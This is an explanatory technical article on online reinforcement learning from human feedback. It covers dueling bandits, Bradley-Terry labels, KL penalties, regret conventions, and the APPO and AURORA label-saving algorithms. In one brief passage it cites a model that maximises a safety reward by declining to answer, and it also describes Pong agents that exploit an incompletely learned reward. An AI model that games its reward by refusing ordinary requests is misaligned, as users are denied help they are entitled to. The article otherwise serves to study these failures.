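# Online reinforcement learning from human feedback: exploration, regret guarantees and the cost of asking

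## What an online learner chooses and what is counted

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a system on people's comparisons of its behaviour, which suits tasks for which nobody can write down a numerical score. A person looks at two attempts and says which is better. The training procedure infers a reward function from many such answers and adjusts the system to earn more of that reward. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta have all used the method on their chatbots. In online RLHF, people continue to make comparisons during training, and they compare outputs that the current version of the system has just produced. The learner, meaning the training algorithm together with the model it trains, therefore influences its own data. It chooses which two outputs the person sees and, in some versions, whether to ask at all. Theoretical work on online RLHF studies how to make these choices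 well and proves bounds on both the reward lost by showing poor outputs and the number of comparisons requested.

### One round

Online RLHF runs for T rounds. *Making RL with Preference-Based Feedback Efficient via Randomization* (Wu and Sun, 2023) describes a general form of each round. The learner starts from a given state and picks two policies, which are rules, possibly random, for selecting an action in each state. It runs each policy once to obtain two trajectories, which are full sequences of H states and actions. It then decides whether to ask a person to compare them. If it asks, the person returns one binary label. Otherwise, it learns nothing about the reward in that round. The learner updates its estimates and policies before the next round.

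A language model fits this scheme if the start state is the prompt. *Exploratory Preference Optimization* (Xie, Foster and colleagues, 2024) treats each token (a word or part of a word) as an action and the text so far as the state, so a trajectory is one complete answer. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Active Queries* (Ji, He and Gu, 2024) treats the whole answer as a single action. This simplification loses little for text, because adding a token changes the state in a fully predictable way, but a robot whose movements have uncertain effects needs the many-step version. Xie and colleagues also label every pair, so the number of labels equals the number of rounds, whereas the learner in the other two protocols can leave a pair unlabelled.

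In offline RLHF, by contrast, someone collects all the comparisons before training starts. Typically both answers in each pair come from the reference policy, the model as it stood before RLHF. The best-known offline method, direct preference optimization (DPO), trains a language model on a static set of comparisons without fitting a separate reward model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) introduced it in *Direct Preference Optimization*. Xiong, Dong and colleagues (2023) point out in *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* that no finite dataset covers the whole space of prompts and answers, and that a learned reward is accurate only on answers resembling the labelled ones. Training then pushes the model towards answers with a high estimated reward, including answers where the estimate is wrong.

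Industrial practice has usually fallen between the two. Xiong and colleagues note that Anthropic in 2022 and Meta, with its Llama 2 models, deployed fresh models to crowdworkers and collected new comparisons roughly weekly. Meta's team started with 1.5 million open-source comparisons and kept them in the data mixture throughout. A protocol with one pair per round idealises this process, and Xiong and colleagues analyse a version with batches of pairs.

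### From search engines to language models

The theory began with web search. In a bandit problem, a learner repeatedly chooses one of several options, called arms, and observes a payoff. *The K-armed Dueling Bandits Problem* (Yue, Broder and colleagues; conference paper, then 2012 journal version) replaced the payoff with a comparison. Its standard example is a search engine on a company's internal network with K built-in ranking functions. The engine can interleave the results of two functions and record which function's results get more clicks. Clicks show which ranking a user prefers, but they don't reliably measure how good either one is. The paper gave an algorithm whose regret grows only logarithmically with the number of rounds, which is the best possible rate up to a constant factor. By 2018 there were enough methods for *Preference-based Online Learning with Dueling Bandits* (Busa-Fekete,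 Hüllermeier and El Mesaoudi-Paul, 2018) to classify them by what each assumes about how the comparisons are generated. One extension, the contextual dueling bandit, lets the best arm depend on a context that arrives at the start of each round, which for a language model is the prompt.

A separate line of work asked people to compare trajectories. Early systems handled small problems with hand-coded features. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) applied the idea to neural networks and showed contractors pairs of video clips one to two seconds long. With 700 labels, their agents nearly matched agents trained on the true reward in eight simulated robotics tasks. With 5,500 human labels, the agents learned substantially on most of seven Atari games, but never got past the first level of Qbert. A simulated one-legged robot learned to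 do backflips from 900 comparisons in under an hour.

The same experiments included an early direct test of online against offline labels. Christiano and colleagues retrained their agents with all the labels gathered at the beginning, using labels computed from each task's true score, and the agents performed poorly. In Pong, some learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, which produced extremely long rallies. The reward predictor had captured only the part of the reward that early play revealed. The test was small, with three to five runs per task, but it shows a failure that more labels from early play might not fix. The study also found that choosing pairs on which several reward predictors disagreed, a crude measure of uncertainty, led to worse performance on some tasks than choosing pairs at random.

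OpenAI researchers then applied the method to language models, most visibly in InstructGPT in 2022. Wu and Sun say InstructGPT used about 30,000 instances of human feedback, far less than the text used for pre-training, and cite the figure as a sign of how hard it is to collect labels at scale. Labels were already a large share of the cost in 2017, when Christiano and colleagues estimated that 5,000 Atari labels required $36 of human labour at the US minimum wage, compared with $25 of computing.

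### What a comparison can reveal

Nearly all of this theory assumes that labels follow the Bradley-Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Let r(x, y) be the reward of answer y to prompt x. The model sets

P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

The logistic function σ converts the difference between two answers' rewards into the probability that the first is preferred. A difference of 0 gives a probability of 0.5, a difference of 1 gives 0.73, and a difference of 5 gives 0.993. Chess uses the gap between two players' Elo ratings similarly, to predict how often the stronger one wins.

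The probability that a person prefers one answer to another depends only on the difference between their rewards. Adding 100 to the reward of every answer therefore leaves every probability unchanged, and no number of labels could reveal the change. The added amount may even vary from prompt to prompt. Rafailov and colleagues call two reward functions equivalent when they differ only by a function f(x) of the prompt, and observe that equivalent rewards produce the same preferences and the same optimal policy. The ambiguity is therefore harmless to a learner that chooses among answers to a given prompt, but it leaves open whether the answers to one prompt are better than the answers to another. The scale of the reward can be learned from labels, because doubling all rewards would make people's choices more consistent.

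A label carries more information about the reward difference when the two answers are more evenly matched. If the first answer wins with probability p, the statistical (Fisher) information in one label is p(1 − p), which is largest at p = 1/2 and shrinks quickly on either side. By the usual large-sample formula, estimating the difference to within a standard error of 0.5 takes about 16 labels if the answers are equally good, about 600 if the true difference is 5, and about 88,000 if it is 10. One label is usually enough to rank a lopsided pair, but sometimes the learner also needs the size of the gap, for instance to compare two good answers that it has only shown beside the same bad one. If their rewards exceed the bad answer's by 5 and 6, they beat it 99.3% and 99.8% of the time, and separating those rates takes many labels.

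Wu and Sun measure this effect with a constant κ, the inverse of the smallest slope of the preference curve over the possible reward differences. In their setting, a trajectory has H steps, each with a reward between 0 and 1, so two trajectories can differ by as much as H. For the logistic curve, κ is therefore 2 + e^(−H) + e^H, which is about 22,000 at H = 10. Because the logistic curve is nearly flat at its ends, many guarantees for online RLHF include a factor exponential in R, the largest possible reward difference. If rewards differ by at most 1 and the preference probability is a straight line in the difference, κ is only 2.

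Real labellers probably make more mistakes than the Bradley-Terry model predicts on pairs where one option is clearly better. Christiano and colleagues assumed a 10% chance that a person answers at random, reasoning that people's error rate does not fall to zero however obvious the choice. Under that assumption, a label on a pair with a reward difference of 5 carries about a tenth of the information it would carry under the plain Bradley-Terry model.

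### The penalty for leaving the reference policy

Maximising the learned reward and nothing else tends to produce bad language models. Xiong and colleagues give the example of a reward for safety, which a model can maximise by declining to answer. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for moving away from the reference policy π_ref, and the usual objective is

J_β(π) = E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref).

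The expectation is over prompts and over answers drawn from π. The KL divergence is the average of log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) over the same answers. It is zero when the two policies agree and grows as they move apart. The weight β > 0 sets the strength of the penalty. (Xiong and colleagues write η for β, while Zhao, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Logarithmic Regret for Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning*, write η for 1/β.) According to Rafailov and colleagues, the penalty keeps the model where the learned reward is accurate and stops it from collapsing onto a few high-reward answers.

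This objective has an exact solution:

π⋆(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x).

The normaliser Z(x) is the sum of π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) over all answers, and it makes the probabilities add up to one. To see why this policy is optimal, take logarithms and solve for the reward, which gives r(x, y) = β log(π⋆(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) + β log Z(x). Substituting this into the objective for a single prompt leaves

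β log Z(x) − β · KL(π ‖ π⋆).

The first term does not depend on π, and the second is zero exactly when π = π⋆. The best attainable value is therefore β log Z(x), and any other policy falls short of it by β times its divergence from π⋆. In the expression for the reward, log Z(x) is the same for every answer to a prompt, so it cancels from the difference between two answers' rewards. A policy alone therefore determines all the reward differences that the Bradley-Terry model needs. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) presents this link between rewards and optimal policies as the key idea of DPO.

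To see the effect of β, suppose there are two answers with rewards 1 and 0, and the reference policy gives the better one only 1% of the time. The optimal policy gives it 2.7% of the time when β = 1 and 99.6% of the time when β = 0.1. Xie and colleagues concentrate on small β because it allows a model to produce answers that the reference policy hardly ever would. A learner that samples from the reference policy will seldom see those answers labelled.

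### Regret, sample complexity and query complexity

Regret is the value a learner loses over T rounds compared with always using the best policy. In a dueling problem, each round shows two trajectories, and authors disagree about which to count toward regret. Let g₁ and g₂ be the amounts by which the first and second trajectories fall short of the best. The last column of the table gives the total regret over 1,000 rounds for a learner that always shows the best trajectory first and one worth 1 less second.

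| What counts | Loss in one round | Where the convention appears | Total after 1,000 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both trajectories | g₁ + g₂ | Wu and Sun; "strong regret" in Yue and colleagues | 1,000 |
| The first only | g₁ | Ji and colleagues | 0 |
| The better of the two | min(g₁, g₂) | "weak regret" in Yue and colleagues | 0 |

Another convention, used in *Batched Dueling Bandits* (2022), averages the two shortfalls and would give 500. The units also vary. Dueling-bandit papers usually measure a shortfall as the best arm's chance of winning minus one half, so a reward gap of 1 becomes 0.23.

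Ji and colleagues count only the first answer's shortfall, arguing that a user who sees several answers will take the preferred one and lose only that answer's shortfall. Strictly, this supports counting the better of the two answers. The first answer's shortfall is never smaller than the better one's, so a bound on the first still covers the case they describe. Their measure does not limit how bad the second answer can be, though someone still has to read it. Xiong and colleagues openly make the same exemption by counting only the main policy's loss, which leaves the second policy free to explore.

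The choice between weak and strong regret can change how fast a bound grows. In *Dueling Bandits with Weak Regret*, Chen and Frazier (2017) designed one version of an algorithm for each measure. The first version's expected weak regret stays below a constant however long it runs, while their bound on the second version's strong regret grows with log T. This difference does not make the first version the better algorithm. Under strong regret, a learner avoids regret only when it compares the best arm with itself. The label on such a pair is a coin flip that carries no information, so every informative comparison adds regret. *Tree-Guided Identify-Then-Exploit* (2026) first identifies a reliable leading arm and then plays it against itself. It treats weak regret, strong regret and finding the best arm as separate goals.

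Regret on the KL-penalised objective adds up J_β(π⋆) − J_β(π_t), where π_t is the policy in round t. It therefore compares the learner with π⋆, which is not the policy with the highest reward. Suppose there are two answers with rewards 1 and 0, β = 1, and the reference policy gives each answer half the time. A learner that always plays π⋆ has no KL-penalised regret, but it gives the worse answer 27% of the time and loses about 269 units of plain reward over 1,000 rounds. A learner that always gives the better answer loses no plain reward but accumulates about 313 units of KL-penalised regret over the same period. Both losses grow in proportion to T. Bounds on different quantities therefore cannot be ranked against each other, although some can be converted. Xie and colleagues note that for small enough β, a guarantee on the penalised objective translates into one on plain reward.

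Sample complexity is the number of rounds a learner needs before it can output one policy whose value is within ε of the best. Losses during exploration do not count, so a learner may show very bad answers throughout and still have a good sample complexity. Low regret does imply good sample complexity, because a learner with total regret G after T rounds can output the policy from a randomly chosen round, which has an expected shortfall of G/T. Regret of order √T then gives a sample complexity of order 1/ε², and regret of order log T gives roughly 1/ε. Zhao and colleagues use such a conversion to compare several algorithms, looking only at the dependence on T. They warn that some of the results rest on preference labels and others, including their own, on directly observed rewards.

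Query complexity is the total number of labels requested. It means little without a regret or sample-complexity bound, since a learner that never requests a label has a query complexity of zero and learns nothing. Ji and colleagues report the two numbers separately and contrast this with earlier work that subtracts a penalty c from the reward for each observation. That approach gives a single total, but someone has to choose c.

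### Reading the orders of growth

Theorems in this field state bounds in order notation. "Regret O(√T)" means that, for large enough T, regret is at most some fixed multiple of √T. The notation omits the multiple, which may be large. For example, a bound of 1,000 · log T grows more slowly than √T but is larger until T reaches nearly 400 million.

A tilde, as in Õ(√T), means that the author has dropped logarithmic factors as well, but authors differ on which ones. Xie and colleagues drop all of them, while Zhao and colleagues drop logarithms of T and 1/ε. Ji and colleagues keep any factor that depends on T, which matters because they claim regret that does not grow with T. Authors may also omit quantities they treat as fixed. The headline bounds of Ji and colleagues do not show the slope of the preference curve, although the margin of error in their reward estimate is inversely proportional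 to the smallest value of that slope. In their comparison, Zhao and colleagues use a footnote to drop an exponential factor from one of the preference-based results.

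## Asking only when unsure: the APPO algorithm

A learner can safely leave a pair unlabelled only if it knows how well it can already predict the reward difference between the two answers. If reward is linear in known features, a simple formula measures this, and Ji and colleagues use it to decide when to ask in their algorithm, APPO (active proximal policy optimization). Their theorem bounds both the regret and the number of labels by limits that do not grow with the number of rounds. It mainly requires that the best answer to every prompt beats every worse answer by at least a margin Δ, and that the learner knows Δ in advance.

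### Linear rewards

In a linear contextual dueling bandit, every answer y to a prompt x has a feature vector φ(x, y), a list of d numbers that the learner can compute. The reward is the inner product θ⋆ · φ(x, y), where θ⋆ is a fixed vector that the learner does not know. In *Provably Efficient Online RLHF with One-Pass Reward Modeling*, Li, Qian and colleagues (2025) explain how to get such features from a language model by removing its last layer and using that layer's inputs. θ⋆ then corresponds to the weights of a new last layer that outputs a reward. For Llama-3-8B, d is 4,096.

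Let z = φ(x, y₁) − φ(x, y₂) be the feature difference of a pair. The reward difference is θ⋆ · z, so each label is a noisy measurement of θ⋆ in the direction z. Labels on one prompt therefore help estimate reward differences on other prompts whose feature differences point in similar directions.

The learner estimates θ⋆ by maximum likelihood, which means choosing the vector that makes the observed labels most probable. Write o = 1 if the person preferred the first answer and o = 0 otherwise. The estimate θ̂ is the solution of

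λθ + Σ (σ(θ · z) − o) z = 0,

where the sum runs over the labelled pairs. The bracket is the predicted probability minus the actual outcome. (Ji and colleagues print it with the opposite sign, but their proof uses this version.) The term λθ, with a small λ > 0, pulls the estimate towards zero. Without it, a few labels that all agree would send the estimate to infinity. Di, Jin and colleagues (2023), in *Variance-Aware Regret Bounds for Stochastic Contextual Dueling Bandits*, added this term so that their learner could skip the initial phase of random comparisons that earlier algorithms needed.

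### Measuring uncertainty about a pair

The learner keeps a d × d matrix that records the directions it has asked about:

V = λI + Σ z zᵀ,

where the sum again runs over the labelled pairs. Its uncertainty about a new pair is the length of z measured by the inverse of this matrix, u(z) = √(zᵀ V⁻¹ z). Suppose d = 2, λ = 1, and the learner has labelled 99 pairs with difference (1, 0). V then has 100 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. A further pair with difference (1, 0) has uncertainty 0.1, while a pair with difference (0, 1) still has uncertainty 1, as it did at the start. A pair with difference (1, 1) has uncertainty 1.005, because the 99 labels bear on only half of the question.

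This length gives a margin of error. With high probability, for every pair and in every round,

|θ̂ · z − θ⋆ · z| ≤ ρ · u(z).

The inequality follows from the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, which separates the error in θ̂ from the direction of the new pair. The confidence radius ρ bounds the error in θ̂ and is of order κ√d, where κ is again the inverse of the smallest slope of the preference curve. (Ji and colleagues write β for ρ and κ_μ for 1/κ.)

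The factor κ appears because V weights lopsided and even pairs equally, although a lopsided pair's label carries much less information. To compensate, the proof treats every label as if it came from the flattest part of the curve.

Adding ρ · u(z) to the estimated difference gives the most favourable value consistent with the data. A learner that picks the answer with the highest such value is using optimism by confidence bounds. An answer can rank first because it is good, in which case the learner loses little by showing it, or because the learner knows little about it, in which case a label reduces that uncertainty.

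### One round of APPO

The policy starts out uniform over a finite set of answers. Each round then proceeds as follows.

1. The learner computes θ̂ from all labels so far, receives a prompt and draws the second answer y₂ uniformly at random.
2. For every answer y, it computes an optimistic advantage over y₂, namely D̂(y) = θ̂ · z + ρ · u(z), where z is the feature difference between y and y₂. It caps this at 2, the largest reward difference the analysis allows. The first answer y₁ is the one with the highest D̂.
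3. If the uncertainty of the pair is at most a threshold Γ, the learner shows the pair without asking for a label and changes nothing.
4. Otherwise, it redraws y₁ from its current policy π_t, shows the new pair and asks for a label. It adds the pair to V and sets the new policy proportional to π_t(y|x) · exp(η D̂(y)), where η is a step size.

The update in step 4 has the same form as the optimum of the KL-penalised objective, with the previous policy as the reference and 1/η as the penalty weight. The algorithm is called "proximal" because each labelled round moves the policy only a limited distance towards answers with a high optimistic advantage.

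### Counting the labels

The number of labels is limited because each one must reduce the learner's uncertainty by a minimum amount, and the total possible reduction is limited. The determinant of V tracks this reduction, growing by a factor of 1 + u² when the learner adds a pair with uncertainty u. The vectors that could still be θ⋆ form an ellipsoid, and for a fixed radius ρ its volume shrinks by a factor of √(1 + u²).

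After n labels, the determinant cannot exceed (λ + nL²/d)^d, where L is the greatest possible length of a feature difference. It started at λ^d. Comparing the two and taking logarithms gives

Σ min(1, u²) ≤ 2d · log(1 + nL²/(dλ)).

The total squared uncertainty over the n labelled pairs is therefore at most of order d log n. If every labelled pair has uncertainty above Γ, with Γ at most 1, this total is also at least nΓ², so nΓ² is at most of order d log n. Because n grows faster than log n, this limits n to about d/Γ², up to a logarithmic factor, regardless of the number of rounds. Ji and colleagues solve the inequality and obtain n ≤ 16 · (d/Γ²) · log(3LB/Γ), where B is an upper limit on the length of θ⋆ and λ = 1/B².

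With a single direction, the number of labels can be calculated exactly. Let d = 1, let every feature difference equal 1, and let V start at 1. After n labels, V = 1 + n and the uncertainty is 1/√(1 + n). With Γ = 0.1, the learner stops asking once 1 + n reaches 100, which takes 99 labels. With Γ = 0.05, it stops after 399. Halving the threshold roughly quadruples the number of labels, consistent with the d/Γ² scaling. With d separate directions of this kind, each needs its own 99 labels at Γ = 0.1. The general bound is much looser, allowing 5,442 labels in one direction for Γ = 0.1 and L = B = 1.

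The paper's derivation of the count has a gap. It requires every labelled pair to have uncertainty above Γ, but the learner applies that test to the optimistic answer and then replaces the answer with a draw from its policy. The new pair may have much lower uncertainty. The draw may even coincide with y₂, in which case either label is equally likely. Keeping the optimistic answer and labelling that pair fixes the gap. The count then holds as derived, and the regret bound follows from a shorter argument that does not involve the policy.

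### From the threshold to the regret bound

The true advantage of the best answer is at most its optimistic advantage. The learner chose y₁ to maximise the optimistic advantage, so the best answer's optimistic advantage is at most that of y₁. The optimistic advantage of y₁ exceeds its true advantage by at most 2ρ · u(z), so the true advantage of y₁ falls short of the best answer's by at most 2ρ · u(z).

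In rounds without a label, the uncertainty is at most Γ, so the shortfall is at most 2ρΓ. Ji and colleagues choose Γ so that 2ρΓ is less than Δ. By the definition of Δ, no answer has a shortfall strictly between 0 and Δ. The first answer in every unlabelled round must therefore be a best answer, so these rounds add no regret, however many there are.

Labelled rounds can add regret, but there are only about d/Γ² of them. Adding up the shortfalls and applying Cauchy–Schwarz gives a total of order ρ√(n · d), or ρd/Γ. Since ρ is of order √d when κ counts as a constant, the condition 2ρΓ < Δ sets Γ near Δ/√d. Substituting this gives the theorem of Ji and colleagues:

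regret Õ(d²/Δ), with Õ(d²/Δ²) labels.

The bound therefore allows an average loss of about Δ per label. For the version with the redrawn answer, the proof needs an extra term for the policy updates, which grows with the square root of the logarithm of the number of answers. AURORA, an earlier algorithm with a guarantee on labels, has bounds that grow with a power of that number.

If the learner sets Γ = 0, it labels every pair with any uncertainty. The same sum with n = T then gives regret of order d√T without assuming a gap. The two regret bounds cross at T = d²/Δ², which is also the bound on the number of labels. With d = 10 and Δ = 0.1, this is 10,000 rounds. Up to that point, the theorem does not guarantee any savings in labels, because a learner that labels every pair also stays within the bound.

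These headline figures omit κ, which enters twice because it enlarges ρ, and the larger ρ requires a smaller Γ. With κ included, the bounds are κ²d²/Δ for regret and κ²d²/Δ² for labels. κ² is about 91 if rewards differ by at most 2, and about 23,000 if they can differ by 5.

The constants and logarithms also matter. For d = 10, Δ = 0.1, rewards that differ by at most 2 and a 5% chance of failure, the confidence radius in the proof is about 200. The threshold must then be below 0.00025, which makes d/Γ² about 160 million rather than 10,000. In practice, a user would tune the radius, as Di and colleagues did for every algorithm in their simulations, but would then lose the formal guarantee.

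### The known gap

APPO needs Δ to set its threshold. If the assumed value is half the true one, the learner may request four times as many labels as necessary. Too large a value is worse, because the learner stops requesting labels before it can separate the best answer from a close rival. It may then show the rival in every later round, so that regret grows in proportion to T, and it cannot correct the error without new labels.

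When Δ is unknown, Ji and colleagues suggest a grid search, which means trying several values and keeping the one that works best. This suits a simulation, where the experimenter can compute regret. In deployment, each trial uses labels, and the learner cannot directly observe the regret it would need to compare the trials.

A positive gap is also a strong assumption for text, because Δ is the smallest gap between a best answer and a worse one across all prompts. Answers tied for best don't reduce Δ. But if a slightly worse phrasing falls 0.001 short of the best answer on just one prompt, the factor 1/Δ² in the label bound for all prompts is at least 1,000,000.

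Even without a gap, the threshold still gives a regret guarantee. Each unlabelled round adds at most 2ρΓ to regret, and total regret is of order ρd/Γ + ρΓT. When d and κ are fixed, setting Γ = T^(−a), with a between 0 and 1/2, gives regret of order T^(1−a) and uses on the order of T^(2a) labels. At a = 1/2, regret is of order √T but the learner may label every round, while at a = 1/4 it needs only about √T labels and regret rises to order T^(3/4).

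### The known features

Linearity lets the learner compute its uncertainty from one matrix, but the learner must be given features in which the reward is linear. With d = 4,096, d² is 16.8 million. Even with Δ = 1 and constants ignored, this is about 270 times the 62,000 labelled pairs in the dataset Ji and colleagues used for their language-model experiment.

Several papers from 2025 replace the fixed features with a neural network, and d then stands for an "effective dimension". *Neural Logistic Bandits* (2025) notes that its analysis lowers an earlier regret bound for neural dueling bandits from κd√T to d√(κT). *Active Human Feedback Collection via Neural Contextual Dueling Bandits* (2025) bounds the shortfall of the final policy by a term of order √(d/T). These proofs tend to require enormous networks. Oh, Park and Paik (2025), in *Neural Variance-aware Dueling Bandits with Deep Representation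 and Shallow Exploration*, reduce the required width from order T¹⁴ to order T⁶, which is still on the order of a trillion units for 100 rounds.

Ji and colleagues propose a more practical variant for language models, ADPO, which replaces u(z) with the size of the predicted reward difference. They state that their theorem does not cover ADPO.

### The free second answer

APPO's regret counts only the first answer. APPO picks the second uniformly at random from the whole set, so that answer's average shortfall does not shrink as the learner improves. If regret counted both answers, it would grow in proportion to T.

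The learner could easily avoid part of this loss by showing only the first answer whenever it decides not to ask for a label, since it then has no use for the second. The second answer would add regret only in labelled rounds, by at most R each time, where R is the reward range. Regret on both answers would be of order d²/Δ + R · d²/Δ², which is larger than the bound of Ji and colleagues but still independent of T.

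A bad second answer also makes the labels less useful. In *Saturation-Insensitive Dueling Bandits with General Function Approximation*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) point out that a comparison can be almost uninformative even when the first answer is optimal, because a poor second answer leaves a large reward gap. APPO draws its second answer at random however much it has learned, so its comparisons do not become more even over time. A learner whose regret counts both answers can reduce it by choosing a strong second answer, which also makes its labels more useful.

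### Earlier linear algorithms

The algorithms before APPO measured regret on the average of the two answers and labelled every round. Di and colleagues describe two that Saha published in 2021. MaxInP drops any answer that another beats by more than the margin of error, then shows the two remaining answers whose difference is most uncertain. Its regret is of order √d · √T. Sta'D pairs the answer with the highest estimated reward with the one whose estimate plus uncertainty bonus is highest. With K possible answers, its regret is of order √(dT log K), which is smaller than MaxInP's when K is modest.

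Bengs, Saha and Hüllermeier extended the model in 2022 to preference curves other than the logistic one. They also proved that with exponentially many answers, no algorithm can guarantee regret below order d√T. APPO's constant regret is consistent with this lower bound, which must come from problems where Δ shrinks as T grows, whereas Ji and colleagues hold Δ fixed.

Their initial exploration phase required feature vectors that span all d dimensions. Di and colleagues removed this requirement with the regularised estimate described above. In the simpler case where a person gives a yes-or-no verdict on one answer, *Logistic Bandits with Õ(√(dT)) Regret without Context Diversity Assumptions* (2026) removes a similar requirement and keeps the smaller √(dT) rate for a finite set of answers.

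Di and colleagues' main result replaces T in the regret bound with the total variance of the labels. Their algorithm, VACDB, has regret of order d√(σ₁² + … + σ_T²) + d, where σ_t² is the variance of the label in round t. If people always choose the better answer, the variance is zero and regret is of order d. In simulations with d = 5 and 4,000 rounds, VACDB had lower average regret than MaxInP and the algorithm of Bengs and colleagues, and its regret fell as the labels became more consistent.

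Under the Bradley-Terry model, however, the benefit is less clear than it appears from the formula. The variance of a label, p(1 − p), equals the slope of the logistic curve, and the full bound has a factor κ in front of the square root. If every comparison is as lopsided as the model allows, each variance is 1/κ and the bound becomes d√(κT), which increases as the labels become more predictable. The proof relies on an estimate of the reward gap, and such labels provide little information about that gap.

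### Cheaper updates and smaller constants

All these algorithms refit θ̂ to the whole history in every round. Li and colleagues put the computation at order t log t in round t, or order T² log T over a full run. Their one-pass method updates the estimate from the newest label alone, then discards that label. It keeps a matrix that summarises the earlier labels, so the computation per round does not grow. To save memory, their language-model implementation approximates products with this matrix instead of storing all d² entries.

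Unlike in V, Li and colleagues multiply each term z zᵀ in this matrix by the estimated slope of the preference curve at that pair, so a lopsided comparison adds little. The learner no longer has to treat every label as the least informative one possible, and its margin of error shrinks by a factor of √κ. With MaxInP's selection rule, regret on both answers falls from κd√T to d√(κT).

In a test on reward modelling with Llama-3-8B, choosing and learning from 6,400 comparisons took 1,489 seconds, compared with 4,982 seconds for a method that refits by maximum likelihood. The two reward models were about equally accurate, at 70.4% and 69.8%.

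Zhang and colleagues go further and remove the exponential factor from the leading term. Their algorithm, SI-CDB, works with any specified class of reward functions, not only linear ones, and keeps a confidence set of the functions that fit the labels almost as well as the best-fitting one. The first answer it chooses is the one with the highest reward under the best-fitting function. For the second, it looks for an answer that has a high estimated reward and whose reward gap from the first still varies across the confidence set. The algorithm weights these two criteria so that the regret on both answers is at most a weighted sum of two errors in the reward gap of the pair shown.

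When both errors are small, both answers are nearly optimal, so their reward gap is small and the label is informative. The sum over such rounds contains no exponential factor. When an error is large, the exponential factor returns, but for linear rewards the number of such rounds grows only logarithmically with T. The bounds for linear rewards are as follows, with constants and logarithms omitted and κ restored.

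| Algorithm | Answers counted | Regret | Labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| MaxInP (2021) | Both | κd√T | T |
| VACDB (2023) | Both | κd√(σ₁² + … + σ_T²), plus a smaller term | T |
| APPO (2024) | First only | κ²d²/Δ | κ²d²/Δ² |
| One-pass (2025) | Both | d√(κT) | T |
| SI-CDB (2026) | Both | d√(RT) + d²R²κ² | T |

The second term in SI-CDB's regret bound is smaller than the first only in very long runs. With d = 10, this takes about 6.6 million rounds when R = 2 and about 2 × 10²² rounds when R = 10. For sample complexity rather than regret, *Avoiding exp(R) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration* claims the first online RLHF algorithm with a bound that is polynomial in R.

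SI-CDB also takes a lot of computation. In every round, the learner must search jointly over all answers and all reward functions in the confidence set, and the guarantee assumes that it finds the exact optimum. Neither SI-CDB nor the one-pass regret algorithm includes a rule for leaving a pair unlabelled.

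## How many labels low regret requires: AURORA and labels with a price

APPO requires the gap Δ to set its threshold. An earlier algorithm, AURORA, requires neither Δ nor linear rewards. *Contextual Bandits and Imitation Learning with Preference-Based Active Queries* (Sekhari, Sridharan and colleagues, 2023) introduced AURORA for contextual dueling bandits. The paper also proved a lower bound on labels: a learner that keeps regret low on every problem must request many labels on at least one of them.

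### How AURORA decides whether to ask

In each round, the learner receives a prompt x, which an adversary may choose, and picks two of A possible answers, both of which count toward regret. The learner starts with a class F of functions that each assign a reward difference to every prompt and pair of answers, and it assumes that F contains the true function. Reward differences lie between −1 and 1, so κ is only about 5 under the Bradley-Terry model.

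An online regression method runs alongside. Before each label it outputs its current estimate f_s, and after the label it updates. The learner keeps every function f in F whose predictions have stayed close to these estimates:

Σ (f(q_s) − f_s(q_s))² ≤ τ,

where q_s is the prompt and pair of answers in round s, and the sum runs over the labelled rounds. The tolerance τ is larger for richer classes. It grows with the logarithm of the number of functions if F is finite, and roughly in proportion to d if F is linear. (Sekhari and colleagues write β for τ.) With high probability, the true function always stays in the set.

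A round then proceeds as follows.

1. For each function still in the set, the learner finds the answer that this function ranks best. These answers are the candidates.
2. If there is only one candidate, the learner shows it twice and does not ask for a label. The true function is in the set, so this answer is optimal and the round adds no regret.
3. If there are several, the learner draws two answers independently from one distribution over the candidates and asks for a label.

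Suppose a prompt has three answers and two reward functions remain in the set. One gives the answers rewards of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1, and the other gives 0.6, 0.5 and 0.4. The reward gaps differ between the two functions, but both rank the first answer best, so AURORA does not request a label. APPO might well request one, because its rule depends on how uncertain the reward difference is, not on whether the ranking is already settled. If the set also contained a third function with rewards of 0.50, 0.52 and 0.10, AURORA would request a label because that function ranks the second answer best, even if the first two answers differ in reward by only 0.02.

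The distribution in step 3 changes once during a run. In each labelled round the learner computes a width, which is the largest disagreement between functions in the set about the reward difference of any two candidates. No candidate can fall short of the best answer by more than this width. While the running total of widths is below γ = √(AT/τ), the learner draws uniformly. After that it uses inverse gap weighting, which gives an answer with estimated shortfall g the probability 1/(A + γg) and gives the remaining probability to the answer the learner currently ranks best. With A = 10, τ = 10 and a million rounds, γ is 1,000, so an answer that seems 0.1 worse than the best has a 0.9% probability and one that seems 0.01 worse has a 5% probability.

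### Guarantees with and without a gap

If every prompt has a unique best answer that beats all others by at least Δ, AURORA achieves

regret Õ(min{√(ATτ), A²τ²D/Δ}), with Õ(min{T, A³τ³D²/Δ²}) labels.

D is the eluder dimension of F at scale Δ. It is the length of the longest sequence of comparisons such that, for each comparison, two functions in F can nearly agree on all the earlier ones but still differ noticeably on that one. For linear functions, D is about d.

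The proof first shows that the width is at least Δ whenever the learner asks. When there are two candidates, some function in the set ranks a wrong answer at least as high as the true best one. The true difference is at least Δ, so that function and the true one disagree by at least Δ. The eluder dimension limits how often the learner can label a pair with that much disagreement to about τD/Δ² times. The factor A² arises because a uniform draw may select the pair with the most disagreement with a probability as low as 1/A².

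The factor A³ in the label bound comes from runs that leave the uniform phase. In such a run, the total width has reached √(AT/τ). Combining this with the gap-dependent limit on the total width gives T ≤ A³τ³D²/Δ², up to logarithms, so even labelling every round would satisfy the bound. The theorem therefore guarantees savings only for runs that stay in the uniform phase.

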